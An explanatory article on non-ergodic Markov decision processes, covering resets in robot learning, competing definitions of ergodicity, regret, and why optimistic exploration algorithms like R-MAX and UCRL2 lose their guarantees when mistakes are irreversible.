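# Non-ergodic Markov decision processes and agents that can request human intervention

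## What is a Markov decision process, and what does a reset do for a learning agent?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices. Each choice earns some immediate reward and changes the situation for the next choice. MDPs are the usual starting point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Some researchers call an MDP non-ergodic when the agent can make a mistake that it can never undo. Trial and error works poorly when such mistakes are possible. One response is to let the agent call a person to fix the mistake, which takes effort, and to limit how much of this help the agent can use.

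### The parts of the model

In one of the simulated test tasks in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a robot has to put a mug on a coaster. The task is deliberately simple. The robot is a single gripper that moves over a tabletop and can grasp the mug when it is close enough, and the coaster can be in any of four places. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this task with six components.

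| Symbol | Name | In the mug task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $S$ | set of states | 12 numbers: where the mug and the gripper are, what the gripper is doing, where the coaster is |
| $A$ | set of actions | 3 numbers: how far to move the gripper in each of two directions, and whether to grip |
| $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | transition probabilities | the odds that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ |
| $r(s, a)$ | reward | 1 while the mug is within a distance of 0.2 of its goal, 0 otherwise |
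| $\rho$ | starting distribution | the odds of each arrangement at the start of a run |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 (0.99 in these experiments) |

"Markov" means that states must be defined so that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. If a mug can slide, its position alone does not determine where it will be a moment later, so the state must also include its speed.

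A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. To say that one policy is better than another, we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and there are two common ways to get one. The first is discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that gets the mug onto the coaster at step 50 and leaves it there earns about 60, while one that takes 150 steps earns about 22.

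The second is average reward, which is the limit of the total reward over $T$ steps divided by $T$, as $T$ grows. Both of those policies then score exactly 1, because a finite delay doesn't affect the limit. Average reward is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a robot finishes a short job, but it is a natural measure for a machine that runs for years. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses it for this kind of open-ended run.

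### Exploration and regret

An agent that knew the transition probabilities and the rewards could work out a best policy by planning, without taking any actions. A learning agent typically knows which actions it has but not what they do, so it has to try them. The robot can't tell in advance that a push near the base slides the mug while a push near the rim tips it over.

Exploration means trying actions to learn what they do, and it competes with earning reward now. If the gripper has found a roundabout route to the coaster and repeats it every time, it collects reward steadily but never discovers the direct route. The crudest fix is to take a random action some small fraction of the time. Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps track of every MDP that is still plausible given its observations, picks the one in which it could earn the most reward, and follows a near-best policy for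 that MDP. An action with unknown effects therefore looks attractive until the agent has tried it often enough to learn what it does.

All this trying costs reward, and regret measures how much. In words, regret is the reward a learner loses over its whole run, compared with a reference policy that started in the same place. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, write it in essentially this form:

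$$\text{Reg}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^{*}_t, a^{*}_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The starred states and actions come from the reference policy, and the plain ones come from the learner. The reference is usually the best possible policy, though Plaut and colleagues use the policy of a human or other supervisor, who need not be perfect. Jaksch and colleagues replace the first sum with $T$ times the best achievable average reward, which is nearly the same in the MDPs they study.

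Some regret is unavoidable, so we judge a learner by how fast its regret grows. If regret grows like the square root of $T$, the learner has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. After a million steps it has lost 1,000 units, or 0.001 per step. The loss per step approaches zero, and theorists call an algorithm with this property "no-regret". If regret instead grows in proportion to $T$, the loss per step stays constant.

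In this formula, the learner and the reference policy run separately, each through its own sequence of states. Some researchers instead measure, at each state the learner reaches, how much better the reference policy would do from there. By that measure, a learner that has ruined its environment loses nothing further, because no policy could do well from that point. Plaut and colleagues think this makes the measure unsuitable wherever errors can be permanent, and their objection seems right.

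### Episodes, and the person who ends them

In practice, experimenters run most reinforcement learning in episodes rather than as one long run. After a set number of steps, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, is returned to a state freshly drawn from $\rho$, and the agent tries again. This return is called a reset. Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which on a robot takes a few seconds to a few minutes. A typical training run involves thousands or millions of episodes.

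A reset does three things for a learning agent, which are easy to overlook because the software does them automatically. First, it undoes success so that the agent can practise again. Once the mug is on the coaster, the robot has nothing left to practise until somebody takes it off, and a robot learning to close a door needs the door to be open. Second, a reset keeps the agent near the states that matter for the task. Sharma and colleagues observed that without frequent resets the gripper drifted towards the corners of the table. Third, a reset undoes failure. Any damage the robot does to the mug lasts only until the episode ends, so in a 200-step episode the robot can't lose more than 200 units of reward through a mistake.

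Sharma and colleagues write occasional resets into the transition probabilities themselves:

$$s_{t+1} \text{ is drawn from } \begin{cases} \rho & \text{with probability } \epsilon, \\ p(s' \mid s_t, a_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At every step, the next state has probability $\epsilon$ of being drawn from the starting distribution, whatever the agent did, so a reset occurs every $1/\epsilon$ steps on average. Ordinary episodic training resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, which puts $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.001. A person who checks in every few hours or days corresponds to roughly one reset per 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Full autonomy means $\epsilon = 0$. Even a tiny positive $\epsilon$ is very different from zero, because a reset eventually comes and no mishap is permanent.

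A reset takes one line of code in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to put the objects back by hand. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRONOS* that researchers have widely overlooked this manual work because so much research happens in simulation, and that the need for it has kept reinforcement learning from spreading to real robots at scale. Their benchmark consists of pick-and-place tasks of 80 steps each. They compare conventional training, which resets the scene before every task, with training that resets it every 320 or 2,560 steps. Between these less frequent resets, the robot works through 4 or 32 tasks in a row, with the objects staying where earlier tasks left them.

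A robot arm can usually drive its own joints back to a standard pose, and Wu and colleagues have it do so between tasks without human help. Resetting the objects it handles is harder. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a low-cost arm with two policies. One moves a cube from the table to a tray and the other moves it back, so each success sets up the next attempt. A camera tracks the cube, and the system calls a person if the cube is neither in its area of the table nor in the tray. This happened once in the first session, which lasted ten minutes and included 11 attempts. The system logs the duration, joint movement and human interventions for every attempt, because even an attempt that needs no help takes time and wears the motors.

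Pairing tasks that undo each other is one of several ways to spare a human the work of resetting. The survey in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) also covers reset policies that the robot learns alongside its main task, and a second robot that acts as a teacher and resets the first. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine. When the task is to plug a graphics card into a motherboard, the routine locates the board and the slot in camera images, grips the card, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position. These methods can save a great deal of labour, but they still need the object to be within a machine's reach.

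### One start, and two ways to keep score

Sharma and colleagues propose to take the convenience away and see what is left. In their formulation the environment draws a starting state from $\rho$ exactly once. After that the agent acts, the state changes, and the run goes on indefinitely. (Their experiments relax this a little. In the mug task a reset comes every 200,000 steps, so the learner gets one where training with 200-step episodes would supply a thousand.)

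At each step $t$, the learning algorithm uses everything it has recorded to choose an action $a_t$ and a policy $\pi_t$, which is its current best guess at how to do the task. The action can differ from what $\pi_t$ prescribes. For example, the robot may take the mug off the coaster to practise, even though $\pi_t$ would leave it there. The same training run can therefore be scored in two ways.

In the *deployment setting*, what counts is the policy that training hands over. Imagine that somebody takes $\pi_t$ away and runs it from a fresh starting state, and let $J_D(\pi_t)$ be the discounted reward it would earn. The formal score adds up the shortfall over the whole of training,

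$$\mathbb{D} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left[ J_D(\pi^{*}) - J_D(\pi_t) \right],$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy, so an algorithm does better the sooner its guesses become good. For the mug task, Sharma and colleagues estimate $J_D$ every 10,000 steps by running the current policy ten times, for 200 steps each. The learner sees none of the data from these tests. They also report the score of the final policy on its own, which is the number a buyer of the robot would presumably care about.

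In the *continuing setting* there is no handover. The robot learns on the job, as a cleaning robot might in the house it has to keep clean, and its score is the average reward it actually collects:

$$\mathbb{C} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The guess $\pi_t$ plays no part in this. Jaksch and colleagues make the same distinction between the performance of a learned policy and performance during learning, and regret as defined above measures the latter.

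The choice of score changes which behaviour looks good. An agent that gets the mug onto the coaster and then sits still does very well in the continuing setting, but learns almost nothing about getting it there from anywhere else. Something similar seems to have happened in the mug task. Of the four algorithms Sharma and colleagues compared, a standard one with no strategy for practising had the highest average reward (0.012 per step, against 0.009 for the runner-up) and the worst final policy.

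If the task takes place on a real table with an edge, and the arm is bolted to the tabletop, the arm may at some point in training try a new push and knock the mug to the floor. In episodic training this is a minor event. The arm can't retrieve the mug, so the agent earns nothing for the rest of the episode, but it has learned something about pushing, and a person picks up the mug.

The arm can still swing, grip and return to its home pose, but no sequence of these movements gets the mug off the floor. With a single start, every later step therefore earns zero. The continuing score is also zero, however well the robot had been doing, because a finite stretch of good work adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. Regret grows by one unit for each step on which the reference policy, on its own undamaged table, has the mug on the coaster. The deployment score holds up better at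 first, since the policy learned so far would still work on a fresh table. But the agent can now learn only from its old records, because it will get no new experience of moving a mug. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, objects similarly spread out between resets until the robot couldn't reach them, and further attempts gave it nothing to learn from.

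## What does it mean for a Markov decision process to be ergodic?

If the mug can fall to the floor, out of reach of an arm bolted to the table, the robot's MDP is non-ergodic in the sense that matters for agents that call for help. But "ergodic" has several meanings. The word comes from the theory of Markov chains, where its meaning is fairly settled. It is harder to define for an MDP because the agent chooses its actions, and a property that holds under one policy may fail under another.

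### From chains to decision processes

A Markov chain is an MDP without the choices and the rewards: each state simply has fixed odds for what comes next. Any MDP turns into a chain once the agent commits to a single policy $\pi$, with

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a chain as ergodic if it is irreducible and aperiodic. A chain is irreducible if it has a positive probability of getting from any state to any other in some number of steps. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of all the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to it. A chain is aperiodic if every state has period 1, which means that the possible return times to a state are not all multiples of some number greater than 1.

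Suppose a machine moves a mug from the table to a coaster, from the coaster to a tray, and from the tray back to the table. This chain is irreducible, but the mug can return to the table only after a multiple of 3 steps, so the period is 3. If each move has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the mug in place, the mug can also return after one step, and the chain is ergodic. The probabilities of finding the mug in each place then settle at fixed values, wherever it started. Without the failures they never settle, because the starting place and the number of steps determine exactly where the mug is. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that in ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics, the word is defined without any condition about periods.

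A recurrent class is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain can never leave. A transient state is one that the chain eventually leaves for good. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

An MDP has a different Markov chain for each policy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) that the main definitions differ in whether they require a condition to hold for every policy or only for some policy. The standard classes come from Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). The table uses the definitions of these classes from Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan's *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), plus Dewanto and Gallagher's definition of "multichain". Here, a "policy" always takes the same action in the same state.

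| Class | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Recurrent, or ergodic | Under every policy, all the states form a single recurrent class. |
| Unichain | Under every policy, there is a single recurrent class, plus possibly some transient states. |
| Communicating | For every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, some policy can take the agent from $s$ to $s'$. |
| Weakly communicating | There is a closed set of states (one that no action leads out of) within which some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. All states outside it are transient under every policy. |
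| Multichain | Under at least one policy, there are two or more recurrent classes. |

Every recurrent MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating MDP is weakly communicating. Definitions vary between papers. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) calls an MDP ergodic only if its chains are also aperiodic, and uses "multichain" loosely for MDPs in general. A footnote in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) states that a unichain MDP need not be aperiodic.

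These classes are used in planning to determine whether the long-run average reward depends on where the agent starts. In a unichain MDP, no policy's average depends on the starting state. In a communicating or weakly communicating MDP, a bad policy's average may depend on it, but Sayedana and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy whose average does not. The classes only partly determine whether the agent can undo its mistakes, which is a separate question.

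### One mug, five sets of moves

A small change to the mug's rotation from table to coaster to tray can change the class of the Markov decision process. In each row below, every move always succeeds.

| Moves available | Class | Can every state reach every other? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table → coaster → tray → table | Recurrent | Yes |
| The same, plus coaster → table | Unichain and communicating, but not recurrent | Yes |
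| The same, plus the option of leaving the mug where it is | Communicating, but not unichain | Yes |
| The same, plus a box in which the mug is delivered, whose only move is box → table | Weakly communicating, but not communicating | No |
| No box, but the arm can also push the mug from the table to the floor, where it stays | Not even weakly communicating | No |

With the extra move from the coaster back to the table, one policy shuttles the mug between those two places and never uses the tray. Under that policy the tray is transient, so the MDP is not recurrent.

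A "do nothing" action has a larger effect. It allows a policy that leaves the mug wherever it is, whether on the table or on the coaster. The table and the coaster are then two separate recurrent classes, so the MDP is not unichain. Arora and colleagues give a simple test for deterministic MDPs, which are unichain exactly when every two cycles in the diagram share a state. Standing still is a cycle of length one, so a robot that can stand still in two different states fails the test. A robot with a "do nothing" action is therefore almost never ergodic in the textbook sense, even if its mistakes are easy to undo.

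The arm can't put the mug back in the box, but nobody would call unpacking a mug a mistake. The definition of weakly communicating allows this irreversible step only because the mug has to leave the box. If the arm could leave the mug there indefinitely, the state with the mug in the box would no longer be transient under every policy, and the MDP would not even be weakly communicating.

The floor is different because the arm can avoid it. One policy leaves the mug on the table forever, while another puts it on the floor, and no action can then return it to the table. The rest of the subject is about this case.

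Now suppose that the arm shakes the table, so that every action, including doing nothing, has a one in a thousand chance of knocking the mug to the floor. The mug then eventually ends up on the floor under every policy, so the floor is the only recurrent class and the MDP is unichain. Oddly, an environment where the loss is certain belongs to a more restrictive class than one where the agent could have avoided it. This classification is correct for Puterman's purpose, because the long-run average reward is zero from every start, but it is nearly useless as a guide to safety.

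### The meaning used in work on safety

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. Puterman calls such an MDP communicating rather than ergodic. Informally, Moldovan and Abbeel mean that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Their standard example of a non-ergodic environment is a model helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. Later work on agents that call for help has kept Moldovan and Abbeel's usage.

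Sharma and colleagues cite them for a definition that looks more complicated. Let an agent start in state $s_a$ and follow a policy $\pi$, and write $m_t(s)$ for the probability that it is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. The discounted state distribution is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\, m_0(s) + \gamma\, m_1(s) + \gamma^2 m_2(s) + \cdots \right].$$

Sharma and colleagues write $\pi$ for both this distribution and the policy. If a run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ before each step, $d_\pi(s)$ is the probability that it ends in state $s$. The MDP is ergodic if, for every pair of states $s_a$ and $s_b$, some policy starting from $s_a$ gives $d_\pi(s_b) > 0$.

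The discounting makes almost no difference. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the sum is positive exactly when the agent has some chance of being in $s_b$ at some step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that the agent occupies only at step 1,000 gets a weight of about 0.0000004, which is still positive. The exception is $\gamma = 0$, which the usual definition of an MDP permits. All the weight then falls on the starting state, so no MDP with more than one state is ergodic. For any other discount factor, "ergodic" in this sense is equivalent to "communicating".

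*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls an MDP "strongly connected" if, for every pair of states, some policy has a non-zero probability of getting from one to the other. Dewanto and Gallagher also list this term as a synonym for "communicating". Xie and colleagues call an individual state reversible if it is in the same connected component as the starting states, meaning that the agent can get there from them and back, and irreversible otherwise. With the floor added, the MDP as a whole is non-ergodic, but the table, the coaster and the tray are still reversible.

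### Possible recovery and certain recovery

Moldovan and Abbeel's formal condition is stronger than the one Sharma and colleagues draw from it. It requires a policy that reaches the target state with probability 1, where Sharma and colleagues require only a positive probability. (Moldovan and Abbeel also average over the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, which makes no difference if the transition probabilities are known.)

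In a finite MDP, the two conditions are equivalent when they are required to hold for *all* pairs of states. Suppose the agent has some chance of reaching the table from each of the $n$ states. If it always takes the action that begins a shortest possible route there, then for some $q > 0$ it has probability at least $q$ of arriving within $n$ steps, whatever state it starts from. If it hasn't arrived by then, the same bound applies from its new state. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after $k$ rounds of $n$ steps is therefore at most $(1-q)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

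This argument depends on every failure leaving room for another attempt. Suppose the mug is balanced on the rim of the table. The arm can try to grab it, which works half the time, and otherwise the mug falls to the floor. No policy recovers the mug with probability above one half. The MDP as a whole fails both conditions because the mug can't be recovered from the floor. But the rim is a *reversible* state by Xie and colleagues' definition, and would be even if the grab worked one time in a million, because the definition requires only that recovery be possible.

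Requiring guaranteed recovery is impractical because nearly every physical machine has a small chance of breaking no matter what it does. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose how probable a safe return must be.

### A fuel gauge and a permanent success

A robot carries ten units of fuel, burns one with each move and cannot refuel. Its state has to include its fuel level, because that affects what the robot can do next. No policy leads from six units to seven, so the MDP is non-ergodic and every move is irreversible, including those that take the robot straight to its goal.

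Adding a count of elapsed steps to the state makes any ergodic MDP non-ergodic, just as limited fuel does, but the robot can still do everything it could do before. Whether an MDP is ergodic therefore depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. The step count can be ignored when deciding whether the agent has returned to an earlier state. Fuel can't be ignored, because a robot with one unit left and three moves from home is stuck. Adding a charging station that the robot can drive to solves the fuel problem, except that running out of fuel on the way there is still irreversible.

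Success can also be irreversible. Suppose the task is to glue the mug to the coaster. Once the glue sets, the agent can never return to its starting states, so by the definition it has entered an irreversible state, even though it has done what its designer wanted. In the continuing setting, this is the best possible result, because the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. During training for later deployment, it is a problem, because the robot can't practise again until somebody supplies another mug.

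Xie and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that the best policy visits only states in the same component as the starting states. Otherwise, they explain, the environment would need a reset after every success. Their method relies on this assumption because it gives any move into an irreversible state a lower reward than any the environment gives. With a glued mug, the robot would therefore learn to avoid finishing the job.

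Baumann and colleagues mention a condition that handles this case better. They call a state *escapable* if the agent can leave it and reach the recurrent class in which the best policy ends up. In the gluing task, that class is the glued mug, so success doesn't count as a failure, but a mug on the floor still does. Because the condition depends on the rewards, a change of task can turn a harmless state into a trap, and the agent has to know the task to tell which states are traps. Plain reachability is cruder, but it requires only the transition probabilities.

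### Do random actions visit every state?

Sharma and colleagues add to their definition the claim that, in an ergodic MDP, a policy that gives every action a non-zero probability will visit every state in the limit.

For finite MDPs this is right. If every action has some fixed chance, every move that is possible in the MDP is also possible in the resulting chain, so the chain is irreducible. TU Berlin's *Classification of States* gives the other half of the argument: a finite irreducible chain is always recurrent. It therefore comes back to every state again and again, with probability 1. (The chance of each action must not shrink to nothing over time, as it does in some exploration schemes.)

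The limit can take a very long time to approach. If a task takes 20 correct moves in a row, with two options each time, and any wrong move sends the agent back to the beginning, random choices need about two million steps on average to complete it once. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their robot that learns to close a door. Random movements would eventually reopen the door for another attempt, but relying on them is inefficient.

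The claim is false for infinite MDPs. For example, suppose an agent on an infinite three-dimensional grid can step to any of the six neighbouring cells. This MDP is ergodic by any reachability definition, since the agent can choose steps that are certain to take it to any given cell. But if it picks each direction at random, it has only about a 34% chance of ever returning to its starting cell, and about a 3% chance of ever visiting a particular cell ten steps away in a straight line. On a line or a flat grid, the same random walk would visit every cell with certainty.

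Robots don't have finite state sets either. The state in the mug task consists of 12 continuous numbers, and if the movements have any smooth random error, the probability of reaching one exact state is zero. Taken literally, Sharma and colleagues' definition would therefore make nearly every physical robot's MDP non-ergodic. It is more sensible to read the definition as referring to a small region around each state instead of the exact state.

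### Ergodic rewards

Baumann and colleagues are mainly interested in something else that goes by the same name. They look at the rewards that one fixed policy earns, and compare two averages. One takes a single time step and averages over infinitely many separate runs, which gives the expected reward at that step. The other follows one run forever and averages over its steps. The reward process is ergodic if the two agree,

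$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k^{(i)},$$

for every step $t$ and, with probability 1, for every run $i$. In a weaker version, *asymptotic* ergodicity, the average over runs has to match only in the limit of large $t$. Baumann and colleagues prove that the weaker version holds whenever the policy's chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class.

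An MDP can be ergodic without its rewards being ergodic, and vice versa. If the arm can move the mug around or leave it where it is, so that every state can reach every other, the MDP is ergodic. But if the policy always leaves the mug in place, and half the runs start with it on the coaster and half on the table, the average reward over runs is 0.5 at every step, while each run's average over time is either 1 or 0. In the shaking-table example, the MDP is not ergodic, but its rewards are asymptotically ergodic because every run ends with the mug on the floor and both averages go to zero.

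The paper's main example is a betting game. A player starts with 100 and stakes any fraction of it on a fair coin, winning half the stake on heads and losing 40% of it on tails. A player who stakes everything gains 5% per round in expectation. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25. But only one player in four is ahead, and a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. The expected value therefore poorly describes what happens to one player over time, even though a player can always reverse a loss with enough luck.

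The paper's introduction describes a delivery robot for which a loss *is* irreversible. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step the trip takes. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an expected $0.99 \times 90$, or about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the safe route.

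Over many trips, however, the safe route earns more in expectation. A robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of 99 deliveries before somebody destroys it, for an expected total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips and keeps earning. If both robots make the same number of trips, the safe one is ahead in expectation from the 23rd trip on. If they work for the same length of time, which favours the direct route because it is twice as fast, the safe one takes the lead in expectation after about 1,900 steps.

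Baumann and colleagues use the robot to illustrate non-ergodic rewards. The direct route's rewards are non-ergodic by their strict definition, because the average over many robots is positive on any given trip, while each robot's own average over an endless run is zero. The rewards are ergodic by their weaker definition, though, because the average over many robots also falls to zero as the crowd destroys more of them. The mistake in preferring the direct route is judging by a single trip, since the safe route has more expected points once enough trips are counted. In the betting game, by contrast, the mistake is relying on expected value at all.

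Discounting leads to the same mistake in a milder form. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a discount factor is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ per step that the run ends for reasons outside the agent's control. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot plans as if it will run for about 100 steps, so a 1% risk per ten-step trip hardly matters. If the points arrive at the end of each trip, the direct route has a discounted value of about 770 and the safe route about 359. The safe route has the higher value only when $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.9992.

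## Why do exploration guarantees fail when mistakes cannot be undone?

The best-known exploration algorithms come with proofs that the learner will eventually do nearly as well as the best policy. These proofs all rely on the learner trying every promising action enough times to find out how good it is, so they fail if a trial can do permanent damage. A cleverer algorithm can't restore the guarantee, because a learner with no other source of information can't tell whether an action is fatal or excellent until it has tried it.

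### Optimism under uncertainty

The usual approach goes by the name "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The agent assumes that anything it doesn't yet know about is as good as it could possibly be, and plans accordingly. One of the simplest versions is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced in *R-max*. It needs a finite list of states and a known maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, and works like this:

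1. Add an imaginary state to the model, in which every action earns $R_{\max}$ forever. Mark every pair of a state and an action as unknown, and pretend that each unknown pair leads straight to the imaginary state.
2. Work out the best policy for the next $T$ steps in this model, and follow it. ($T$ is roughly how long the best policy takes to bring its average reward close to its long-run value.)
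3. Record what happens. Once the agent has tried a pair often enough, mark it as known and replace the pretence with the observed reward and frequencies.
4. Return to step 2.

The agent explores as a side effect of choosing whatever looks best in its model, which is usually an unknown state-action pair if one is within reach. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, over any $T$ steps, the agent either earns nearly as much as it could have from its current state or has a reasonable chance of trying an unknown pair. There are finitely many pairs, and each needs finitely many trials, so the agent eventually has nothing left to explore and earns near-optimal reward from then on.

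In the proof, "often enough" means at least $(4NTR_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$ trials per pair, where $N$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ sets how far the agent's reward may fall short. With four states, $T = 10$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about four billion trials. A practical run would surely need far fewer, but if the action is a push that sends the mug to the floor, the agent can't try it even a second time.

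UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, replaces the two labels "known" and "unknown" with a sliding scale. If the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times, it treats as plausible all transition probabilities $\tilde p$ that are close enough to the observed frequencies $\hat p$:

$$\sum_{s'} \left|\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{14\, S \log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1, N(s,a)\}}}$$

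From here on, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions in each state, rather than the sets themselves. The current step is $t$, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. A similar interval covers the rewards. Within these limits, the agent shifts as much probability as it can towards the most valuable state and plans a policy on that basis. It keeps this policy until it has doubled its number of trials of some state-action pair, then recalculates.

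The left side of the inequality can never exceed 2. For an action the agent has never tried, the right side is larger than 2, so every outcome is plausible and the agent assumes that the action is certain to lead to the best state. With four states, two actions and $\delta = 0.1$, an agent at step 1,000 would need about 150 failed pushes before it could rule out that the next push was certain to succeed.

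### Where the proof needs a way back

For rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, from any starting state and for every $T > 1$,

$$\text{Reg}(T) \;\le\; 34\, D\, S \sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

The regret here is $T$ times the best achievable average reward, minus what the agent actually earned. The number 34 is a constant from the proof. $D$ is the diameter, the longest expected travel time between any two states when the fastest policy is used:

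$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps needed to get from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

For the mug that an agent can move from table to coaster to tray and back to the table, or leave where it is, $S = 3$, $A = 2$ and $D = 2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound after a hundred million steps is about 13 million units of regret, or 0.13 per step. After one million steps, the bound is larger than $T$, which makes it useless because an agent can't lose more than one unit per step.

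The diameter enters the proof through the agent's overestimates of its reward. The average reward predicted by the optimistic model is at least that of the best policy (up to a small error), so the agent's regret is at most about the amount by which this prediction exceeds the reward it receives. Most of this excess arises because the agent overestimates how often its actions will lead to good states. Each such error adds to this excess by roughly the error in the probability multiplied by the difference in value between good and bad states.

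The error in the probability shrinks as the agent gathers data, but the difference in value also needs a limit. An agent in a state $s'$ can reach any other state $s''$ in at most $D$ steps on average, lose at most one unit per step, and then carry on as if it had started there. So $s''$ can be worth at most $D$ units more than $s'$. Adding up the errors over all pairs and all $T$ steps gives the bound.

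Once the mug is on the floor, it can't leave. The coaster is worth one more unit than the floor for every remaining step, so the difference in value grows without limit as the number of remaining steps increases. The diameter is infinite, which makes the right side of the bound infinite, so it provides no guarantee.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $D$ in its worst-case regret. Jaksch and colleagues show that for any algorithm, any $S$ and $A$ of at least 10, any large enough $D$ and any $T \ge DSA$, there is an MDP in which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. If we set $D = T/(SA)$, the largest value this allows, the lower bound becomes $0.015\,T$. With 10 states and 10 actions, this happens when the longest journey takes a hundredth of the whole run. The agent then loses a fixed share of its reward, even though the MDP is still ergodic and mistakes can be undone.

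### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a small example to show that every algorithm fails when mistakes are permanent. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0 forever. The action that leads to Heaven is action 1 in world A and action 2 in world B, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in.

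Let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks action 1 at the first step, and count the reward from that step on. The best policy earns $T$ in either world. The agent's expected regret is therefore

$$(1-p)\,T \;\text{ in world A}, \qquad p\,T \;\text{ in world B}.$$

The expected regrets in the two worlds add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Later observations can't help, because by then the agent can't move between Heaven and Hell. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly $T/2$ in both worlds, and any other probability $p$ does worse in one of them. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, which a no-regret algorithm is supposed to avoid.

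Prior odds can lower the agent's expected regret, but the regret is still proportional to $T$. If the agent has good reason to think world A is 90% likely, it can pick action 1 and bring its expected regret down to $0.1\,T$.

Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third action lets the agent stay where it is and earn 0.6 per step. The agent learns nothing about the other two actions by waiting. If it waits forever, it loses 0.4 per step in both worlds. That is less than it would lose on average by choosing between the other two actions at random, but its regret still grows linearly. An optimistic agent would eventually take one of the untried actions, because it would assume that each earns 1 per step.

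Any theorem that promises low regret must therefore rule this example out somehow. Theorists have several ways of doing so.

### Assuming that every mistake can be repaired

Most exploration guarantees assume that the MDP is communicating, or that somebody resets it regularly. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present this as "a harmless technical assumption" although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. When it fails, the algorithms still run, but their guarantees no longer apply. In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation of a Mars rover, R-MAX gets stuck.

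The diameter can also be infinite without a trap, if the list of states includes some that can't be reached. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a standard simulated taxi task. Each state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, which makes 500 combinations, but 100 of them can't be reached from any permitted start. An optimistic learner assigns these states the highest possible reward and can never fully rule out that some action leads to them, so it keeps trying to reach them. In the paper's simulations, the regret of UCRL2 grew in proportion to $T$ on this task, but the algorithm learned normally once the 100 states were removed.

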